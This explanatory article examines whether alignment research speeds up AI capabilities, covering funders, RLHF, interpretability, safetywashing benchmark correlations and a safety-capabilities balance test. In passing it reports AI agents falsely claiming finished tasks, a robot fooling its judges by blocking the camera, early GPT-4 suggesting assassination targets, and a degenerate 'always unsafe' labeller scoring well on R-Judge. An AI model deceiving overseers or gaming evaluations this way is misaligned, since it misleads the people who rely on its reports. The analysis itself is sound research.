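# Capabilities externalities as a reason not to fund alignment research

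## What a capabilities externality is, and the argument for not funding

A capabilities externality occurs when research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) has the side effect of making AI systems generally more capable or bringing capable systems sooner. Some funders and researchers see this as a reason not to fund a safety project. They have applied this reasoning mainly to building better AI agents, training methods that use human feedback, and the study of what happens inside neural networks.

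Suppose a university group asks a foundation to fund work on AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, such as finding and fixing a bug in a company's software. These agents sometimes delete files they should have kept, or report a job as finished when it isn't. The group proposes adding a second model that checks each step before the agent takes it. If the method works, the agent will make fewer dangerous mistakes. It will also finish more tasks, because one bad step can ruin a long job. Assuming that errors are independent and the agent can't recover from any of them, an agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes a fifty-step task about 36 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent per step, it completes about 78 per cent. The foundation can't fund the gain in reliability without also funding the gain in capability, because the same improvement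 produces both.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, faced a version of this choice in 2023, when it offered money for tests of what agents can do. It eventually granted $25 million, but it ruled out proposals whose main aim was to build a better agent. It conceded that even the tests might speed up dangerous AI, but judged that their benefits outweighed the risk.

### Alignment, capabilities and who pays

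In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes alignment research as the study of how to make AI do what people intend without causing harm, and how to keep people able to supervise and control it. General capabilities are abilities, such as reasoning, coding and planning, that help with almost any task.

The line between alignment and capabilities is blurred. A chess program that wins more games does more of what its programmer wants, so on a loose definition every gain in skill is also a gain in alignment. Many researchers therefore reserve "alignment" for what a system is trying to do, and "capabilities" for how well it can do it. Even so, some projects count as both. The step-checking agent, for example, fits both definitions in the essay *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, which defines alignment work as making AI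 systems safe, reliable and consistent with human values, and capabilities work as enhancing and expanding what the systems can do, including better performance on existing tasks.

Philanthropies, governments and AI companies all pay for alignment research. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, offered grants of up to $1 million, and larger ones of $1 million to more than $5 million, in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. UK AISI runs *The Alignment Project*, a fund that awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million in its first round. Its backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, Schmidt Sciences, and several companies that build or sell AI (Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI). UK AISI says the fund totals £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AI companies also employ their own alignment researchers. Some of the money for alignment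 therefore comes from firms that would profit from any gain in capabilities.

Economists use the word "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the smoke that a factory's neighbours breathe. A research grant is an agreement between a funder and a researcher, but once the researcher publishes, any AI developer can use the result, and how they use it affects the public. For example, the Alignment Project is funding Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to study a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training. The safety aim is to make the outcome of training easier to predict. According to UK AISI, they will also test whether a change to one component of the network speeds up training and improves performance. Faster training would be useful to every developer.

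An externality can be good or bad. More capable AI writes better software and may help find medicines, so someone who expects little danger from it will count the spillover as a benefit. Only those who think faster AI progress is dangerous will count it as a harm.

### The three disputed directions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. Safety researchers adopted RLHF to teach goals that nobody can write down as a formula, and *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* gives it as the most prominent example of alignment work that also improved capabilities.

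Agent scaffolding is the software around a language model that turns it into an agent. It consists of prompts, memory, tools, and a loop that carries out the model's chosen action, returns the result and prompts it for the next action. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Scaffolding that splits a task into readable steps helps people follow what the agent is doing, and it can also let the same model do more.

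Interpretability is research into what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs. Researchers may use its findings to detect internal signs that a model is deceiving its users, and engineers may use the same findings to build better models.

All of this work can affect the alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time given up to have an aligned system instead of an unaligned one.

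### Differential technological development

The idea of favouring some technologies over others for safety is older than the dispute about alignment grants. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom wrote that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent its development, but people can influence how fast each technology arrives, and hence the order. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, and called this differential technological development. For example, he wanted defensive nanotechnology in place before many powers had offensive nanotechnology, and vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors developed ahead of biological weapons. He considered developments that advance offence and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible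 country made them.

Advocates of leaving some alignment research unfunded apply this principle within AI. They treat alignment as the protective technology and general capabilities as the dangerous one, and they object to projects that advance both. Bostrom, however, listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point and that its early arrival would help against other risks. His observation about commercial technology is also a problem for anyone who hopes to slow AI down by refusing grants.

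### The argument for restraint

In this debate, restraint means declining to fund or do a piece of alignment research because of its expected capabilities externality. The case for restraint depends on five premises.

1. The work speeds up progress in general capabilities.
2. The speed-up would not have happened anyway.
3. Faster progress in general capabilities raises the risk of catastrophe.
4. The harm from the faster progress is greater than the project's benefit to safety.
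5. Refusing the money prevents the work, or at least delays it.

If all five hold, the funder should refuse. Few people reject every one of them, and the camps in the debate differ mainly in which one they reject first.

Some people doubt that alignment research speeds up capabilities much. They argue that progress depends on chips, capital, trained engineers and the far larger number of people who work on capabilities full time, and that a safety paper with a different aim can add only a little. Researchers who do abstract theory also doubt it, because they think their results are too far from current systems for developers to use. But if unusual work like theirs did produce a breakthrough, it could speed up capabilities more than mainstream work would, because nobody else was about to find the same thing.

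The second premise concerns the counterfactual speed-up, or how much sooner AI reaches a given level than it would have without the project. People who reject this premise appeal to replaceability, the degree to which others would have done the same work at about the same time anyway. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the London AI safety company Conjecture describes this as one of two common arguments it finds too weak. But the argument has some historical support, because several people independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting, the technique of asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

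Conjecture thinks that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) above 10 per cent should regard speeding up public progress towards it as "obviously bad", though it allows that extreme circumstances might require it. Accelerationists disagree because they expect large benefits from AI and want them soon. Some safety researchers also disagree. They share Conjecture's fear but worry about an overhang, meaning easy improvements that nobody has made yet and that someone could make very quickly once money arrives. They think that making those improvements early leaves fewer for later, when AI is more dangerous and each month of delay is worth more. The clawback is the part of today's speed-up that is offset by slower progress later. Conjecture's essay names the wish to avoid overhangs as the other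 argument that fails to meet its standard of evidence. Conjecture replies that closing an overhang is itself a way of discovering capabilities sooner, and gives chain-of-thought prompting as an example. A small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known, and Conjecture holds that this gap slowed progress drastically. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* asked what reason there was to think that the slowing had been drastic. The history shows that a useful idea can stay obscure for a while, but not how much faster AI would have advanced if the idea had spread at once.

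Alignment researchers who experiment on current models mostly dispute the fourth premise. They accept that their work has some spillover but hold that it helps safety more than the spillover harms it. A project's safety–capabilities balance is how much it advances safety compared with how much it advances general capabilities, and some researchers have proposed measuring this with benchmarks. The strictest advocates of restraint think a favourable balance is not enough. They argue that part of alignment research needs serial time, meaning calendar time for steps that must happen in sequence and that extra people cannot speed up. A theory may need years of thought before anyone can ask the next question. If that slow work is the bottleneck, a project that yields two units of alignment for every unit of capabilities can still do net harm, because it reduces the time left for the slow work and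 hiring more people later cannot make up the loss. The two sides disagree about the nature of the alignment problem as much as about any particular grant, which is one reason the dispute has lasted.

Some people dispute the fifth premise because they think a refusal changes very little. A rejected applicant may find another funder, or join an AI company and do the work there. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* describes capabilities research as inevitable, or at least hard to slow, given its economic value, the competition between organisations and researchers' own taste for visible results. This objection differs from the appeal to replaceability, which is about whether other researchers would make the same advance, not whether this applicant would find other money. A highly original applicant with several offers may be irreplaceable and still impossible to stop. A refusal may easily stop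 a weaker applicant who has no other source of money, but that will hardly matter if five other groups are doing the same work.

A grantmaker can also take capabilities externalities into account without accepting the full argument. UK AISI received more than 800 applications in its first round and chose 60. If two projects look equally good for safety, a funder with that much choice may prefer the one with the smaller capabilities externality, even if it doesn't believe the other would do harm on balance. Many people who reject restraint as a rule would accept this practice.

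### Harmful, hopeless or already paid for

A research direction may receive little philanthropic money for reasons unrelated to capabilities externalities. A funder may consider the work hopeless because it believes the method will not scale to more powerful systems or the problem is too hard. Or companies may already be paying for the work. A firm that sells an AI assistant has its own reasons to make the assistant follow instructions, so a foundation may well decide that its money would add nothing.

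These two reasons fit the criteria that philanthropic funders usually use. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page for applicants to a research training programme, lists assessing possible grants by importance, neglectedness and tractability as one of the tasks for trainees with that funder's technical safety team. Hopeless work scores low on tractability, and work that companies already finance scores low on neglectedness. Either judgement can reduce a grant's estimated value to zero, but not below it. The externality argument claims that the project's value is negative, meaning the world would be better off without it even if it cost nothing.

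The practical consequences also differ. A funder that considers a method hopeless should change its mind when the method starts to work. A funder that stays out because companies are already paying for the work should come in if they stop, or if they neglect a part of the problem that brings no revenue. A funder that considers the work harmful may grow more worried as the results improve, and will want other funders to stay out too. Keeping results unpublished could partly address the concern about harm, since it would give other developers less help, but it would not address the concern that a method doesn't work.

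The reasons also conflict with one another. If companies already pay for a line of research, a grant probably does little to advance either safety or capabilities. If a line of research is hopeless in every respect, it cannot speed anything up. A critic who calls a project both hopeless and harmful must therefore mean that it will fail as a safety measure but still make AI more capable. Some critics of RLHF hold this position, which is coherent but needs evidence for both claims.

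An exclusion by itself also doesn't reveal a funder's motive. In the call where it ruled out better agent designs, Open Philanthropy also ruled out AI tools to assist doctors and studies of language models' values, because it was looking for tests of what agents can do.

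## How alignment research can speed up AI progress

The argument against funding alignment research depends first on the claim that this research speeds up AI progress. It could do so if developers reuse its methods, earn more from better-behaved models, use its findings to design better networks, compete for high scores on its tests, or hire the people it trains. It could also fix failures that make developers hesitate to release a model.

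Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) use the term "relative progress problem" for the general danger that an alignment project will advance capabilities more than it advances the safeguards against them. Their paper, *Safeguarding the safeguards*, is written for governments, foundations and other public-interest funders. They still expect alignment work to be highly beneficial if funders take precautions.

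### Developers reuse a safety technique

Developers can use training methods published by safety researchers to make their next models better at ordinary tasks. RLHF, for example, has taught models both to refuse harmful requests and to write better summaries. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed teaching AI complex human goals through debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Guest and colleagues point out that the same proposal described how debate could make image classification more accurate.

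Safety and capabilities overlap partly because more intelligent models avoid some failures. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans further ahead. It can accomplish harder goals, but it may also act more prudently and avoid steps it can't undo. A researcher can therefore raise a safety score by making the model generally more capable.

Some researchers deliberately pursue alignment work that also improves performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends improving the performance of safe designs, so that developers give up less by choosing them. This lowers the alignment tax, but it doesn't make the best AI any better if a safe design only catches up with an unsafe one that developers already have.

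An alignment method also won't speed up AI progress in this way if developers already have an equally good method, or if it changes what a model tends to do without changing its abilities. For instance, training a model not to seek power won't make it better at writing code.

Alignment funding can sometimes support capabilities research directly, without a safety technique as the starting point. Guest and colleagues warn that researchers who want to advance capabilities may describe their work as alignment to get money or computing power. They think this is most likely in large funding programmes with a broad scope and loose definitions.

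### A better-behaved model sells better

Customers pay more for a model that does what they ask. The developer can spend the extra revenue on training a larger model, and the first model's success makes it easier to raise capital. Competitors may respond by investing more. Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" after the release of ChatGPT. Companies also use AI to improve the chips, algorithms and data that go into new AI, so a more useful model can speed up that work directly.

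But customers don't pay for every safety property. Few would notice that a model avoids seeking power in some rare situation, and some would prefer a model that refuses less. The effect is strongest for alignment work that also improves the product, and companies have their own reasons to fund that work. Extra revenue also doesn't speed up progress if a developer already has plenty of money but can't get enough chips or electricity.

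More computing power doesn't always reduce safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a mathematical model of competing developers whose inputs become cheaper. In the model, the effect on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more computing power.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (p(doom) is the probability of an AI catastrophe) starts from the opposite assumption, that safety measures slow down the companies that adopt them. It argues that without regulation, cautious companies adopt the measures and fall behind, leaving a more reckless company in the lead. A measure can't both strengthen its adopter and hold it back overall, so a funder who worries about revenue should look at measures that pay for themselves, and one who worries about reckless companies should look at measures with a high alignment tax.

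### Understanding a network suggests a better design

Interpretability researchers work out how a network performs a task, and engineers can use the explanation to improve the design. Poli and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they could not have extended the length of text their models handle without inspiration from interpretability. Such research will speed up progress more widely only if its findings hold in networks other than the ones studied and engineers have not already reached the same designs by trial and error. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental insights add much to deliberate work on capabilities.

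Even if each alignment paper has only a small chance of speeding up AI progress, there are many papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify the papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It counted 2,328 safety papers. Interpretability was the most common topic, with 657 papers.

A count of how often capabilities papers cite safety papers would help to measure this route and the reuse of techniques, but none appears to exist. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* leaves citation networks to future work. The nearest evidence is about the opposite direction, how much safety research depends on capabilities. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* scored safety papers on this dependence, and the median score rose from 2 to 3 among the most-cited quarter. Influential safety research therefore tends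 to rely more on capable models, but this doesn't show that it helps anyone build them. Citations would also be an imperfect measure, since authors cite papers they haven't used and companies use papers without citing them.

### A published test becomes a target

Developers make faster progress when they can measure it. A safety researcher may publish a set of long software tasks to test when AI agents become dangerous, and a developer may then train its agents until they score well. The test gives the developer a goal, quick feedback, and sometimes material to train on.

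A test from alignment research can speed up AI progress only if developers adopt it and its score rewards general ability. A test of whether a model lies about its intentions helps developers less than a test of programming. A developer that already has good private tests may gain little from either.

Most safety tests don't attract unusual attention. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) compared papers that introduce safety benchmarks for language models with other papers on the safety of these models. The benchmark papers had lower averages on all five measures of influence, including about 55 fewer stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. But among papers on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, the benchmark papers had more stars and more citations relative to their age. These averages combine attention from safety researchers with attention from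 everyone else, and they are a poor guide to the rare test that the whole industry adopts.

### Trained people and prestige flow to AI companies

Grants for alignment research also pay to train people whom AI companies may then hire to build more capable models. People concerned about safety have also founded AI companies. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a group of senior researchers left OpenAI because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic between December 2020 and February 2021. Anthropic became another leading AI developer, though it also does safety research. Guest and colleagues add that DeepMind and OpenAI were also founded partly because of worries about AI risk.

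Warnings about dangerous AI can have a similar effect, because they tell people how powerful AI might become. Guest and colleagues think further warnings probably add little to this effect, now that AI receives so much public attention.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a 2024 survey of 72 alumni of MATS, the research training programme, or 46 per cent of those from its first four rounds. Of the respondents, 78 per cent were working on alignment or control, and one person (1.4 per cent) reported working on capabilities. Two more reported capabilities work but answered too late to be included in the statistics. By their own descriptions, one of the three was in Anthropic's pretraining team, which runs the first and largest stage of training, another combined pretraining there with alignment, and the third worked on start-ups meant to improve safety. The share working on capabilities is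 small, but more than half of the alumni didn't reply, and those who had left alignment may have been less likely to.

Later figures don't show how many MATS alumni work on making AI more capable. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says that about 80 per cent of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, which leaves open what the rest do. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025, at least half of the respondents from each round it analysed reported a link to a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI. But the survey recorded the type of employer, and many people at these companies work on safety.

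*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records from 2010 to 2022 and found that AI workers as a whole increasingly moved to a small set of leading firms. If alignment trainees follow the same pattern, many will end up at companies that build frontier AI. No published study appears to track how many then move from safety to capabilities work.

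Some people do leave research groups for companies that try to advance AI. Fortune reported that Tamay Besiroglu planned to leave Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, for Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. A move like this speeds up AI progress only if the person would not have done the same work without the earlier job and the company could not have hired someone equally good.

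### Fixing visible failures makes deployment easier

A company may hold back a chatbot that insults its customers. If alignment research stops the insults, the company can release the chatbot, though it may still have unnoticed faults. Many more people then use the model, even though the research didn't make it more capable. Some governments are also considering rules that require AI decisions to be explainable, and better interpretability could help companies comply.

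Guest and colleagues describe three ways this can go wrong, besides the relative progress problem. One is a false sense of security. People may believe a system is safer than it is. For example, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object fooled the people judging it by putting its hand between the object and the camera. People may also infer from well-behaved current systems that future ones will be safe. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not use RLHF to make its Bing chatbot (Sydney) behave better before release. Its strange behaviour did little damage and alerted the public to alignment problems, and RLHF might not have worked on more capable systems. Companies can also create false confidence deliberately, by doing work that looks good but does little to reduce risk.

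The "dangerous valley" can arise even when the developer judges the risk correctly. Suppose a developer would earn £1 billion by releasing a model and lose £10 billion, which is everything it owns, in a catastrophe. If it cares only about its own money, it will release the model when the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. Suppose also that the public would gain £3 billion from the release but lose £300 billion in a catastrophe. For the public, the release is worthwhile only below 1 per cent. The valley is the range from 1 to 10 per cent, where the developer releases the model although the public can expect to lose by it. At 15 per cent, the developer does not release the model. If alignment research cuts the risk to 5 per cent, the developer releases it, and the public can expect to lose £12 billion. If further research cuts the risk to 0.5 per cent, the public can expect to gain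 £1.5 billion.

This argument depends on the developer holding the model back when the risk is high. If it would have released the model at a 15 per cent risk anyway, perhaps because it feared a competitor, the same research would have cut the public's expected loss from £42 billion to £12 billion. Guest and colleagues would rather change the developer's decision, for example by requiring a licence for risky models, than stop the research.

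*AI Safety* (2024) makes a related argument about a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and falls further. The same applies to AI if a serious failure is certain, a more powerful system does more harm when it fails, and safety measures only postpone the failure. Unlike the dangerous valley argument, this one applies even if the developer bears all the losses. It doesn't hold if safety measures can prevent the failure altogether.

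The value of alignment research depends largely on whether safety comes by degrees. If each improvement makes failures a little less harmful, the research helps even when it leaves the problem unsolved. But if a system is either safe or catastrophic, and safety is very hard to reach, another alignment project will probably leave the system unsafe while removing the everyday faults that kept it off the market. For example, a household robot that injures people would become sellable once that fault was fixed, even if it would still become dangerous after acquiring some new ability.

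Funding alignment theory could do more good than funding experiments on current models, but it could also do more harm. Companies would do many of the experiments anyway, so a grant for them may only free the companies' own money for capabilities research. Companies have less reason to pay for theory that any competitor could use, so a grant for theory is more likely to add research that would not otherwise exist. That research could include the last step needed to make an unsafe system profitable.

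The remaining problem in *Safeguarding the safeguards* is the bad principal, a person or organisation that controls an aligned system and wants to misuse it. A totalitarian government could use an obedient AI for mass surveillance, and better alignment would make the system more useful to it. Alignment makes misuse harder when the would-be misuser is a customer, because a model aligned with a responsible developer will refuse. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible to its users, and that early version suggested assassination targets to a tester posing as an anti-AI radical. OpenAI then trained it to be less harmful before releasing it.

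### What refusing one grant can change

Some of the ways alignment research can speed up AI progress bring dangerous AI sooner, while others change how people use it. One funder can also do more about some of them than others.

| Route | What it changes | Likely effect of refusing one grant |
|---|---|---|
| Reused technique | The date | A delay, if nobody else is close to the same method |
| Better sales | The date, through investment | Very little, because companies pay for work that sells |
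| Better designs | The date | Little for common methods, perhaps a delay for an unusual finding |
| Test as a target | The date, if the test rewards general ability | Developers go without that test, unless someone else builds it |
| People and prestige | The date, through hiring and new companies | At most one trainee fewer, who may join a company anyway |
| Fixed failures | Mainly use, but revenue from deployment can also affect the date | Very little, because developers fix many visible failures themselves |

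Refusing funding is therefore most likely to stop an original technique or test whose author has no other source of money, and it has much less effect on the field as a whole. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* linked only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text it could retrieve to known safety organisations or funders. That is a lower limit, because the search missed some connections, and conference papers exclude many reports and informal publications. But if the figure is roughly right, most published safety research would continue even if all those funders refused to pay for it.

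## Testing whether a project improves safety more than capabilities

A funder can stop a single technique more easily than a whole field, so it needs a way to tell which techniques add to general capabilities. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a test in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, and some calls for proposals now apply a version of it. Researchers measure how much a new method improves its target safety property, such as the share of attacks a model withstands. They then check whether it also raises scores that tend to reflect general capabilities, such as image recognition accuracy or points in Atari games. Hendrycks and Mazeika favour work that improves safety more than capabilities, and they advise more cautious researchers to look for methods that leave general capabilities roughly unchanged.

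Proponents of this test don't consider capabilities bad in themselves. But a more intelligent model may avoid some accidents and cause others, so a method that raises both safety and capabilities scores has an unclear effect on total risk. Pretraining, for example, made models more accurate and better at coping with unusual inputs, so a safety researcher has to improve safety more than such general advances would have anyway.

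### A worked example

A hypothetical program sorts photographs and should warn its operator when a photograph is unlike any in its training data. Two teams try to improve the warnings. One trains the program to report low confidence on a collection of odd pictures (outlier training). The other pretrains it on many more photographs. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Version of the program | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Share of strange photographs that trigger a warning |
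|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 60% |
| After outlier training | 80% | 72% |
| After more pretraining | 86% | 72% |

Both teams gained 12 points on safety. Suppose that among existing programs, each extra point of accuracy comes with two extra points on warnings. The six points of accuracy from more pretraining then account for the whole gain in warnings, and anyone who made a photo sorter that much more accurate would have got the same result. Better accuracy can't explain any of the 12 points gained from outlier training. If another method had reached 72 per cent on warnings with 82 per cent accuracy, the trend would explain four of its 12 points and leave eight. That method would improve safety relative to capabilities, but a funder who wanted no capabilities externality at all would still reject it because it also raises accuracy.

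Real image classifiers show a similar pattern. Hendrycks and Mazeika found that more accurate classifiers were generally better at detecting anomalies, but that some methods improved detection without changing accuracy much.

They also speak loosely of a "safety-capabilities ratio", but calculating it literally would be misleading. For outlier training, it would mean dividing 12 by zero. A method that gained three points on safety and one on accuracy would have a higher ratio than more pretraining, although it would do little for safety. A point of accuracy also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of danger. The invented table doesn't show whether six points would bring dangerous AI closer by an hour or a month. This uncertainty is one reason Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of caution, rejects "it helps alignment more" as a sufficient defence of a project.

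### Honesty and power-averseness

Hendrycks and Mazeika's best-known example is truthfulness, which they divide into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An honest model says only what it believes, so a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is honest but inaccurate. Teaching it that the capital is Canberra makes it more truthful, but also more knowledgeable and so more capable. A calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on honesty and calibration and leave accuracy to others.

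In an essay on research problems, Hendrycks noted that even honesty research could improve capabilities. A lie detector might reveal knowledge that a model has but doesn't normally show, which developers could use to improve its performance. He also listed the criticism that researchers goad models into lying in contrived situations.

MASK is a benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks) built to separate honesty from accuracy. It first records what a model believes, then tests whether the model will contradict that belief under pressure. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), it has more than 1,500 examples. In some of them, the model must continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Honesty therefore doesn't seem to improve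 with scale alone, and a researcher who improves it has probably achieved something that ordinary progress would not have. A method that improves honesty could still improve capabilities too, so each method needs its own test.

Power-averse models avoid gaining more power than their task requires. Money, passwords and computing power help an agent achieve almost any goal. Penalizing the agent for collecting them removes useful options and makes it slightly worse at its job, so Hendrycks expects this research to avoid capabilities externalities by default. But a company or an army may not want an agent that limits its own power. Power-averseness passes the test easily because it restricts what the agent can do, which also gives it a high alignment tax, and the test doesn't account for whether anyone will adopt the method.

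Learning to please users across many tasks, by contrast, will tend to make a model more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest teaching models about things people value for their own sake, such as friendship and knowledge, rather than about which summary of a book they like best.

### X-Risk Sheets

Scores can't capture everything, so Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote the X-Risk Sheet ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), a questionnaire that researchers fill in for their own papers. Eight of its 15 questions are about long-term safety, including whether the method conflicts with competitive pressures. Six are about the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is open. One of the six asks researchers to name a way their own work could speed up capabilities or bring catastrophe closer. Another asks whether general intelligence or education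 predicts how good people are at the skill in question. If it does, training a model in that skill may make it more capable overall.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers. One paper was on adversarial training, which trains an image classifier on pictures that an attacker has altered to fool it. The method lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures and made training more expensive, so its capabilities externality looked small, though they noted that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models.

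A harder case was Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with labels for moral and immoral actions. To run their experiments in reasonable time, its developers modified a popular software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 faster. In the sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged that this contributed to capabilities research, but they left the relevant box unticked because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. This replaceability argument may well be right. However, Hendrycks and Mazeika also co-wrote the Jiminy Cricket paper, so although they disclosed the side effect, they were judging their own work when they decided that it didn't count. A funder who uses the sheet would do better to have someone outside the project check the answers.

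### Safety benchmarks that measure general ability

The balance test only works if the safety score measures something other than general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for the benchmarks researchers commonly used at the time. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

"Safetywashing" gives each of 26 chat models a capabilities score based on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. The benchmarks were first rescaled to have the same average and spread. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then found the weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models and became the capabilities score. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model for its day,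 scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed, so the most capable model is the least safe. For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at about 0.82. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low.

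| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers | 0.62 |
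| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally when making decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | It resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capabilities, and Ren and colleagues concluded that intuition doesn't reliably predict which ones. ANLI and GCG both test whether a model withstands inputs designed to fool it, but ANLI's correlation with capabilities was 0.82 and GCG's was −0.28. A benchmark with a low or negative correlation isn't necessarily good. WMDP's correlation is negative almost by definition, because it counts hazardous knowledge as unsafe, and a model with more general knowledge also knows more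 about pathogens.

Calibration shows how a score can mix the two. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence, and p is how often it is right at that confidence. The first part is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model always gives 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time, while another always gives 90 per cent and is right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.09. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on calibration error alone.

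The table is weaker evidence about some fields than it looks. Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench reward answers that people like, which is not what most alignment researchers mean by alignment. GPQA's developers intended it for experiments on whether people can get reliable answers from an AI that knows more than they do. Such an experiment succeeds if the people reach the right answers, which is different from the AI scoring well on its own. Ren and colleagues reply that current evaluations in this field don't separate the two. If so, the field needs better experiments, but the correlation doesn't show that its methods add nothing to safety.

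### What later studies found

The models in *Safetywashing* are now old. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. It compares the benchmarks with one another instead of calculating a single capabilities score. Benchmarks of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed with each other as much as two benchmarks of the same ability did, which supports summarising general capabilities in one number. But benchmarks said to measure the same safety property often ranked the models differently, so a project may pass the balance test on one and fail it on another.

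Desai and colleagues also confirmed an older warning about BBQ, a test of social bias. In 2024, accuracy on the BBQ questions that give enough information to work out the right answer had a 0.77 correlation with capabilities. They found that BBQ accuracy was still more closely related to results on reasoning tests than to results on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

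The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for the safety of AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges which were unsafe. When the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, it correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When it counted only how many safe records the model recognised as safe, the correlation was 0.16. On R-Judge's official score, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models with valid results. A method could therefore appear to improve safety by making a model label every record unsafe.

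Wang and colleagues also showed that a small sample can easily mislead. Across seven models, those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). Across 18 models, the correlation was close to zero (+0.02). The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are a more reliable sample than seven, but a funder shouldn't read much into the difference between correlations of, say, 0.35 and 0.45.

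### What the test can miss

A correlation across models doesn't show that a particular method increases capabilities. Large models do well on TruthfulQA partly because they know more. A researcher might teach a small model to reject the misconceptions in the benchmark's 817 questions without improving its mathematics. A method could also improve a benchmark with a low correlation and still make the model more capable. Comparing the same model before and after applying a method is much better evidence of the method's effect.

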